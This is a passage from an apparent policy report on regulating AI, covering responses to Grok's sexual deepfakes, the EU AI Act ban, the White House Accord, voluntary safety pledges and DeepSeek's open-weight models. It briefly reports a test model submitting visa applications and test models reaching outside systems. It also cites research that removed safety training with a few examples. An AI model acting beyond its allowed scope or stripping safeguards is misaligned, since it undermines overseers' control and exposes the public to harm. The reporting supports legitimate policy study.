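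Ofcom obtained changes to the app anyway, by talking to the company. In January xAI blocked people from using the app to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes. By October the company, renamed SpaceXAI, had also stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography with Grok's image tool, and its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom also found that X was showing some age-restricted pornography to accounts that had not proved their age, and X fixed this. After nine months, however, Ofcom had gathered its evidence on the question that prompted the investigation but was only beginning to decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks so, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

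The October limits did nothing for people outside Britain because they depend on a UK internet address. As Mann notes, the Online Safety Act does not require a platform to restrict what people in other countries see. X's own changes in January may have had a wider effect, since reports describe them as changes to the feature without mentioning a particular country. They probably benefited people in places where no authority had acted. No public evidence shows whose pressure X was responding to. Ofcom's deadline of 9 January fell within a day of X's decision to restrict the feature to paying users, but the Commission, the Paris prosecutor and several other governments were also putting pressure on X that month.

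### The Commission and the missing risk assessment

Two duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, should have applied before the launch. A very large platform must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, and it must send the Commission a separate assessment before introducing a function with a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X did either for Grok, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). It has also widened an older investigation to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommendation system.

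Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread on X as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok, and she rejects the possible defence that it is a separate product from another company. Based on the companies' legal and technical links, she concludes that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. If it rejects her view, a platform could keep a risky tool out of its assessment by giving the tool to a sister company.

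X had been filing these reports for years, so the Commission could have asked before December 2025 why Grok was missing from them. But the Commission relied heavily on what the company chose to report, as under the AI Act.

The case is also slow. The Commission opened an earlier investigation into X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025 over misleading verification badges, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. A fine over Grok could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. By early December 2026, the Commission had still fined only X and the shopping site Temu under the DSA, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*.

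### Who could change the model

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had a clear power in these cases to make xAI retrain the model behind Grok. They could require X to change its service, for example by filtering requests or switching the feature off, and that may have been enough to stop the images appearing on X in large numbers. But the model could still make them, so any other product that used it would need its own filters.

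The ICO probably comes closest to the model, because data-protection law covers the personal data that developers use in training. In October 2026 it reported that its supervision programme had led ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, to make or promise changes. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) explains that the programme originally included xAI, but that the ICO paused that part after opening its formal investigation into Grok. The ten therefore do not include xAI, the developer that prompted the most concern.

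The ICO got the other companies to provide clearer information, give people better ways to exercise their rights, and assess safeguards more rigorously. These changes affect how companies explain and check their work more than what a model can do. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices are hard to reconcile with UK data-protection law, and said it was raising the law's limitations with the government.

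### Sectoral rules in twenty jurisdictions

Like Britain, many countries rely on separate regulators for particular fields. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, reading statutes, guidance, strategies and bills in the original between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They used AI to help extract the provisions, and outside experts checked the results. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying AI, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found no rules in one of these areas, they recorded the absence as a result.

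They found 101 instruments containing 382 relevant provisions. Twenty-five of the instruments each cover a single sector, and these contain 97 of the provisions, about a quarter. Financial services has the most sectoral provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. Health has eight. All the sectoral instruments come from ten of the 20 jurisdictions.

Regulators in those ten countries may still have power over AI. The study, a working paper, includes a law only if it defines general-purpose AI or responds to risks specific to it. This rule would usually exclude a general privacy or consumer statute that never mentions AI, even though an authority could use it against an AI company. The study also leaves out military rules and court decisions, and it counts what the texts contain without measuring how well anyone enforces them.

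### For and against sectoral regulators

One clear advantage of sectoral regulators is that companies already answer to them. Schwab and colleagues class 15 of the 21 financial provisions as enforceable in practice, although all of them are in guidance and none creates a statutory duty. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance knows the supervisor will raise it at their next meeting. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Businesses resisted at first, but chatbots on shopping sites there now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed.

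Ofcom's early response to Grok supports the same argument. It already had a law to enforce, staff and contact with X, so it could demand an explanation within a week of the launch. By January 2026 it had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms under the Online Safety Act and issued six fines, including one against a "nudification" site (a service that digitally undresses people in photographs) for lacking proper age checks. A new AI regulator would have needed years to build that record, and might not have been given the powers to do so. Schwab and colleagues found 31 bodies that governments had created specially for AI. Only four have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill.

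The weakness of sectoral regulators is that they can do little about the model. Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions apply to providers, and only four concern evaluation of the model, none of which is enforceable. The provisions that sectoral regulators can enforce concern systems that a supervised organisation is already running.

Each regulator also sees only part of what happens. Under every serious-incident reporting duty in the study, one company or public body reports on its own product or service, and no authority is responsible for combining the reports. If one model produced sexual images on a social network, leaked patients' details in a hospital and gave borrowers false information, three regulators might each receive a report about a minor problem. A failure can also go unreported because it fits no regulator's definition. For example, a financial supervisor's rules may mention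 service outages and suspicious transactions, but a serious AI failure might involve neither.

The UK relies on this approach more than most. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen British instruments on general-purpose AI, of which only two are binding law, and both are sectoral. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator.

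The Grok case gives the committee's proposal mixed support. Ofcom could not investigate how the app made illegal images because the Online Safety Act did not give it that power, and a single regulator applying the same Act would have lacked it too. Extending the Act to all chatbots would probably have helped more, and sooner. But Ofcom was examining X's conduct as a platform while the ICO was examining Grok under data-protection law, and the model's safety was neither regulator's main responsibility. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An authority that supervised developers might have asked about this before the launch, if it had a right to the information and enough staff to use it. The committee's two proposals therefore depend on each other, but the bill matters more, since a new regulator could do little without new powers.

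### The ban that followed

The EU responded by amending the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, eleven months after the flood of images, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text. The ban covers putting such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

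A general image generator can also break the ban. Providers must include adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). This duty applies whether or not anyone posts the result, so in the EU it should cover the private use of an app that Ofcom could not investigate in Britain. However, many of the pictures Grok made in January showed people in bikinis, and a realistic picture of a stranger in a bikini, though humiliating, may not meet the ban's definition, which refers to "intimate parts".

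Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament behind the ban, argues that the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with these images, so banning the technology made more sense than reprimanding platforms. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes him and also reports doubts about how authorities will apply the ban to services based outside the EU. Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. Her case is good for X because, if her reading of the DSA is right, X already had to assess Grok before releasing it, and a second law would not have made the Commission check any sooner. Her case is weaker for the Grok app and for small nudification services, which may not have the duties of a very large platform.

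The Commission's first step under the new ban still relied on the DSA. On 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An app's maker may be anonymous or far away, but the app stores are run by large companies that do business in Europe and can remove the app.

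Lawmakers moved unusually quickly on this ban, which targets a harm that millions of people had just seen. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the same package of amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are meant to prevent harms that had attracted less attention. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines on its scope until 8 January 2027.

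## The White House Accord and other voluntary codes

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act, and President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Instead, on 29 September 2026, he and executives from six companies signed a page of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a name some commentators use, is the Accord's subtitle and not a separate agreement.

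### The four layers

The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, is meant for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Each signatory agrees to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways";
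2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work;
4. have an independent committee of the board of directors receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The controls cover training, so a company could find a fault before any customer sees the model. Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had that chance with Grok. But the auditor judges whether the controls operate as intended, not whether the model is safe, so a company with undemanding controls could pass if they run as designed.

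The Accord's signatories were Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Meta's choice is easier to understand because the Accord demands much less than the Code. It requires no report to a regulator and has no statute behind it.

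The single-page accord sets no threshold for a frontier model, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations, and no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, points out that it neither creates a common auditor nor specifies one method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves. The promise about hacking, which followed several disclosures of test models reaching outside systems, doesn't make clear whose intentions count. If a customer uses a model to break into a hospital's network, for example, the customer intended the break-in but the developer probably did not.

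The Accord sets no penalties for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but constitutions are enforced by courts. Companies that break their promises might still face action under general law. Arnold & Porter mention lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices, and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, if a listed company's failure to keep its public commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation. Both routes work better against precise promises, because a court can establish that a company never hired an auditor, but whether its controls were "robust" is largely a matter of opinion.

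### From September to December

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to bring a federal case over a deceptive promise. El Cronista noted at the time that nothing yet released gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which means around February 2027.

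An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The incident prompted the task force's first action, which was to tell AI companies to report such incidents and warn that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that failed to report an incident.

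The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet.

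These dates are probably the most useful addition to the Accord so far, because from January anyone can ask a company whether it has an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. And a company that only aimed to hold a board meeting has kept its word even if the meeting never happens.

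### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also change a voluntary commitment before it has to act on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

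Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its place in frontier safety research. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). On that reading, the pledge mattered only when it would be hard to keep, and Anthropic removed it before then.

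Anthropic and the critics argue from much the same observation, that a promise to stop alone is very hard to keep, but they disagree about whether the company should have made it anyway.

### Two firms and one promise

The following example shows when competition leads developers to weaken voluntary promises. Suppose developers A and B have both promised to hold back each new model for extra safety work, which costs 2 units of profit. They share a market worth 10 units, and if they behave alike, each gets 5. If only one weakens its promise, it releases sooner and takes 8, leaving 2 for its rival.

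Accidents cost both firms money, because customers and politicians blame the whole industry. In the middle column below, each firm loses 3 for every weakened promise, whichever firm made it. In the right-hand column, each firm loses 6 whether one or both of them weakened their promises.

| What the firms do | Each weakened promise adds damage | One weakened promise does all the damage |
|---|---|---|
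| Both keep the promise | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| A weakens, B keeps | A 5, B −3 | A 2, B −6 |
| A keeps, B weakens | A −3, B 5 | A −6, B 2 |
| Both weaken | A −1, B −1 | A −1, B −1 |

When each weakened promise adds damage, A gains 2 by weakening its promise, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, and −1 instead of −3 if B does not. B reasons the same way, so both weaken their promises and get −1, when they could have had 3 by keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people usually mean this when they argue that competition destroys voluntary codes.

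When one careless firm is enough to cause the full damage, A prefers to keep its promise if B does (payoffs of 3 against 2) and to weaken it if B does (−1 against −6). This is an assurance game, and Anthropic's reasoning resembles it. The firms can keep their promises without being forced to, but each must be confident that the other will. If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability q, keeping is worth 9q − 6 to A and weakening is worth 3q − 1. Keeping is better only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%.

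An audit could supply that confidence, but only if B hears the result. Under the Accord the auditor reports to A's board and has no duty to publish, so B learns little and customers have nothing to react to. Publishing the results would inform both. Suppose customers would withdraw business worth 3 from a firm they knew had weakened its promise. If they have an even chance of finding out, the expected loss is 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2 in the middle column, so the firm still benefits from weakening its promise. If published audits raise that chance to 90%, the expected loss is 2.7, which is more than the gain. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert with standing access to the company, might raise the chance further.

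A legal penalty works even if customers do not care. In the middle column, any expected fine above 2 makes keeping the promise the better choice. In the right-hand column, an expected fine of 2 lowers the confidence A needs from 83% to 50%. A firm that would keep its promise if its rivals did has good reason to want a law that binds them all, which may be why some industry leaders have asked Washington for regulation that Trump has refused.

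The numbers are invented and leave out harm to the public. They also depend on the firms agreeing about the danger. If A expected to lose more than 5 from each weakened promise, it would keep its own promise without any audit or fine. IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) notes that the Accord's signatories differ over the scale of the risks. The same code may therefore be easy for one company to keep and hard for another.

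### How promises become state law

California has made some of these promises enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before release, and notify the state of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

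SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it writes, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A company can still lower its standards, as Anthropic did in February, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns that in about 26 minutes, whereas the AI Act's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. SB 53 probably changes the payoffs in the table more through publicity than through fines. California does have one advantage over Brussels, which is that five of the Accord's six signatories have their headquarters in the state, so its courts can reach their offices and records directly.

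New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to begin registering in November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would make the Accord's third layer a legal duty, while California does not require outside audits.

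Congress could pre-empt these laws, meaning override them with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft legislation to override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The White House (2026) has since proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, but it was still only a proposal in July.

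Another order, signed the same day as the Accord, called for a draft federal definition of "super intelligence" by late November. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can adopt it, and that a new definition could change which products fall under existing federal laws.

The elections of 3 November 2026 changed none of this immediately, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. A month after the vote, the administration was still negotiating voluntary deadlines. The California and New York laws should both be in force by the time the new members take their seats, so a federal override would remove protections that people already have.

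### Speed, expertise and a first draft

The first argument for voluntary codes is speed. If the companies meet their December deadline, they will have outside auditors within 93 days of signing the Accord, at least a year before Illinois requires audits. The EU could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years after adopting the law.

Companies also know their own systems best. Clayton has pointed to finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. But those regulators had legal powers over most of those firms. In 2004 the SEC also started a voluntary programme, in which the largest American investment banks could choose to let it supervise their whole group. It closed the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that voluntary regulation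 did not work.

A code can also serve as a draft for later law. The Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Arnold & Porter expect legislators to borrow from industry practice, and courts may treat a common standard as evidence of reasonable care. Zuckerberg called the Accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

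Voluntary codes have a mixed record of becoming law. President Biden's administration presented the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in July 2023 as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order followed that October, and Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the commitments in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress never passed the legislation. California, by contrast, required safety frameworks that leading developers were already publishing voluntarily. A voluntary code seems to become law when a legislature already wants one, and the White House currently does not want one.

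### Developers that did not sign

The Accord was meant to get every frontier developer to adopt the four layers, but no Chinese or European company signed. The French developer Mistral already has duties under the AI Act and has signed the EU's Code, so its absence matters less. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, Chinese developers of open-weight models, have made no comparable promise to Washington.

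American customers could impose the standards on suppliers that never signed. Arnold & Porter expect some of the standards to appear in contracts and government purchasing terms. If the Indian firm behind WardNote wanted to sell to an American hospital, for example, the hospital might insist on a model with an outside audit, which would give the Canadian developer a reason to commission one. This works only where someone negotiates a contract, and a firm can download an open-weight model without contacting its developer.

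Trump's other voluntary scheme may have the same gap. In June 2026 he ordered a system under which developers can submit frontier models for government review before release. The review reportedly lasts up to 30 days, with the models held in high-security environments. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the scheme appeared to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Some open-weight developers also feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

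In the payoff table, a foreign rival that has promised nothing can be treated as a B that always weakens. Weakening too then raises A's payoff by 2 in the middle column and by 5 in the right-hand column. A large enough fine could still make A keep its promise, but A would lose money to a competitor the law doesn't cover and would complain to its government. Trump makes a similar argument about China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

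That argument has some force against a long pause by one country, at least if the rival is close behind, but much less against the four layers. An auditor, an internal team and a board committee cost a large developer little compared with training a model, and they need not delay a release unless they find a problem.

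## DeepSeek's open-weight models: a supplier beyond the regulator's reach

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, wrote to the two Chinese companies that run the DeepSeek chatbot because it thought the data of millions of Italians might be at risk. It asked which personal data the companies collected, from where and why, what legal basis they had, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what they used to train the model, and how they informed people whose data they had taken from the web. The companies had 20 days to reply, according to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025).

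The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to them.

The Garante rejected this in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The app had gone from the stores, but the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still log in. The companies were therefore offering a service to people in the EU, which is enough under Article 3(2) of the GDPR to bind a company with no office there. The Garante found that their privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, that they kept the data in China without the required safeguards, and that they had no European representative. It ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately,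 under threat of fines and criminal penalties.

The Garante's announced block on DeepSeek had little effect in practice. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reported that people who had already installed the app could still use it and that the website remained open. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers, which does not include the largest ones, and the association was willing to talk but did not block the site. The Garante had no power to make providers block it. Italian law allows such orders against pirated football and illegal betting, but not against breaches of privacy.

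Italy could address part of this problem without China's help, because the internet providers are within its territory and parliament could give the Garante power over them.

### Where DeepSeek cooperated

South Korea's privacy commission got a better response two weeks later. DeepSeek acknowledged neglecting some Korean rules on personal data, and on 15 February withdrew its app from the local stores while it worked on the problems. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used DeepSeek on their phones in one week of January, according to TRT World's *DeepSeek faces global heat as South Korea pauses app download*. As in Italy, installed copies and the web version kept working. The service returned to normal at the end of April, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026).

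DeepSeek later cooperated in Italy too, but with a different authority, the competition regulator AGCM. AGCM had objected that the chatbot did not properly warn Italians about "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Its only notice was general and not translated into Italian. In December 2025 AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian and further work on reducing the errors. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the commitments, which DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out. Displaying warnings in Italian will make it harder for DeepSeek to argue that it is not in the Italian market.

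The cost of complying may explain some of the difference. A warning banner is cheap, while the Garante's objections covered where DeepSeek stores its data, which would be expensive to change. DeepSeek may also have been overwhelmed in January 2025, when it was limiting registrations because of cyberattacks, but that can't explain much because it was already cooperating with South Korea by mid-February.

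The lack of a European office is also not a complete explanation. In July 2026 the Garante used the same territorial rule to fine the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, which has no EU office either. The company had translated its privacy notice into Italian during the investigation, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*.

In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app from their app stores, arguing that its transfers of personal data to China made it illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Both companies refused. According to *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*, the commissioner then planned to use the Act's complaints procedure and, if that failed, to go to a certified dispute-settlement body.

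Other governments restricted their own staff. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, Taiwan's government departments stopped using it that month, and the Czech public administration followed in July. These bans are much easier to enforce because the government employs the people and owns the computers, but they don't cover the rest of the population.

### The app, the hosted service and the weights

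All these measures concerned DeepSeek's app or its online service. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and a state that wanted to keep the models out altogether would have to deal with three separate things:

| What a state might block | Who can act | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The app | Apple and Google, in their national stores | Installed copies, the website and the weights |
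| The hosted service, which DeepSeek runs on its own servers | Internet providers, if the law lets an authority order them to | Connections routed through other countries, the same model on other companies' servers, and the weights |
| The published weights | Websites that offer the files for download | Every copy that someone has already downloaded, and every model built from one |

Once someone has downloaded the weights, free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run the model on a computer with no internet connection. The largest models need expensive servers, but compressed and smaller versions run on ordinary machines. The developer can't monitor or disable these copies. Even a complete block of DeepSeek's website in Italy would not have affected a firm in Milan running the model on its own server, because that server never contacts DeepSeek.

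That firm would also have avoided most of the Garante's objections. Its users' data would stay in Milan, and the GDPR would bind the firm itself, which the Garante can inspect. The same would be true of the Portuguese hospital in the WardNote example if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. But *Beyond Training* notes that proposals to supervise AI through the big cloud companies would not cover local copies.

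Local hosting does not change the model. A model that gives bad medical advice or helps with cyberattacks when run in China will do the same when run in Milan.

### The American removal order

The United States has gone further than the others, though only for its own government. On 24 July 2026, the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, signed an order that bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", including products that run DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The order does not cover defence or intelligence systems, and private citizens may still download and run the models.

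The government did not publish the order until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days from issue to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, so that period ended in September, before suppliers could read the order. Many suppliers must now check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek on a government contract and report any use they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

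The order's scope is unclear because, as Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, pointed out, it does not define "developed using". It might cover any model derived from DeepSeek's, or even software whose programmers once used DeepSeek to write or test some code. Cornelißen (2026), in *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden*, reports her view that nobody could check this. A supplier can probably find out whether its product contains a DeepSeek model, but it has little chance of finding out which chatbot each programmer used.

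The order's reasons also fit the hosted service better than the weights. They mostly concern data that reaches servers in China, and American hosting would prevent most of that. The government makes its argument about the models themselves in one sentence, which says they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and supports it with an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app. The worry has some basis, since a model could have faults that its buyers cannot see, but it applies equally to other open-weight models, and the order names only DeepSeek. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* mentions Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen as Chinese models that have caused similar concern. The order itself doesn't stop an agency from replacing DeepSeek with one of them.

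### Who answers for the model in Europe

Suppose the Indian firm behind WardNote had built it on a model downloaded from DeepSeek, without contacting the company. DeepSeek would normally still be the model's provider under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the EU market.

However, the Act requires less of a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The developer has only two of the four basic duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 54, it also does not have to appoint a European representative. A Chinese developer of open models may therefore have duties in Europe but no representative there for the AI Office to contact.

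All these exemptions end if the model has systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, seems to fall well below the threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek says the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training would have taken about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

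The Indian firm could also become a provider if it changed the model enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. For a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24. A substantial medical fine-tune might use 2 × 10^22 operations, only 2% of the threshold. A hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could finish it in a little over two days, but would need nearly four months to reach the threshold. Such a fine-tune would therefore not give the firm any duties as a provider of the model.

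If the firm did cross the threshold, its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document what it had changed and summarise the new training data, but it would not have to reconstruct DeepSeek's work. If the original model had systemic risk, the stricter duties would apply to the modified model as well.

If the firm does not know how much compute the original model used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines provide a substitute threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The example above would still fall below it, but a fine-tune using 5 × 10^22 would exceed it. A developer that does not publish its compute figure can therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise have avoided.

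The one-third rule has a sensible purpose, since the AI Office could not supervise everyone who modifies a model. By 2025 the repository Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them small variations on others. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. On a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, ten short examples repeated several times might come to 50,000 tokens, or about 10^16 operations, which is a hundred-millionth of the threshold in the WardNote example. Gomes concludes that the rule cannot catch the most dangerous modifications.

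A firm below the threshold still has some duties. WardNote is itself an AI system, so its maker would have to follow the rules for high-risk medical systems once the EU applies them. The ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images also applies to anyone who sells one in the EU, however little fine-tuning they did.

In one case, the guidelines treat a firm as the provider of a model it has not modified. This happens when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, but the firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The AI Office then has someone to pursue, but the firm would have to provide documentation and a training summary for a model it did not train, and might be unable to produce them. In practice, the rule probably works as a warning not to use such models in Europe.

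DeepSeek's letter to the Garante would be a weak basis for applying this rule. It concerned only the Italian market, and DeepSeek's website kept serving Italians afterwards. A restriction in the model's licence would be much clearer, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows use anywhere.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters for the most serious risks depends partly on how capable the open-weight models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute cited a gap of four to eight months. Both figures are about a year old, so they are only a rough guide to the models of late 2026. The gap can also vary widely by subject, and a model that is close behind in mathematics may be much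 further behind in cyberattacks.

A gap of that size would leave governments little time. If a regulator learned in January that a closed model could help someone build a weapon, an open model with the same ability might appear between April and September. By early December 2026, the AI Office's first inquiry into model providers had lasted more than three months, and the office had sent its questions to companies that could still change or withdraw their hosted models.

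Closed developers may have some control over the gap. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If the agencies are right, some of the open models' progress depends on access to closed ones, and American developers could slow it by detecting and blocking the accounts involved. Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much progress that would prevent.

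### Restricting release or allowing it

The main argument for restricting the release of weights is that a release can't be undone. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model can add a filter, close a user's account or withdraw the model. After publishing the weights, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch. Anyone can keep the old copy to exploit the fault, or remove the model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that safeguards could be removed in a few minutes with a few dozen training examples.

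Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, replies that closed models have the same weakness, since the ten-example attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Gomes is right, but OpenAI runs that service and can inspect the examples, refuse the job or close the account, which a developer cannot do once someone has downloaded its model.

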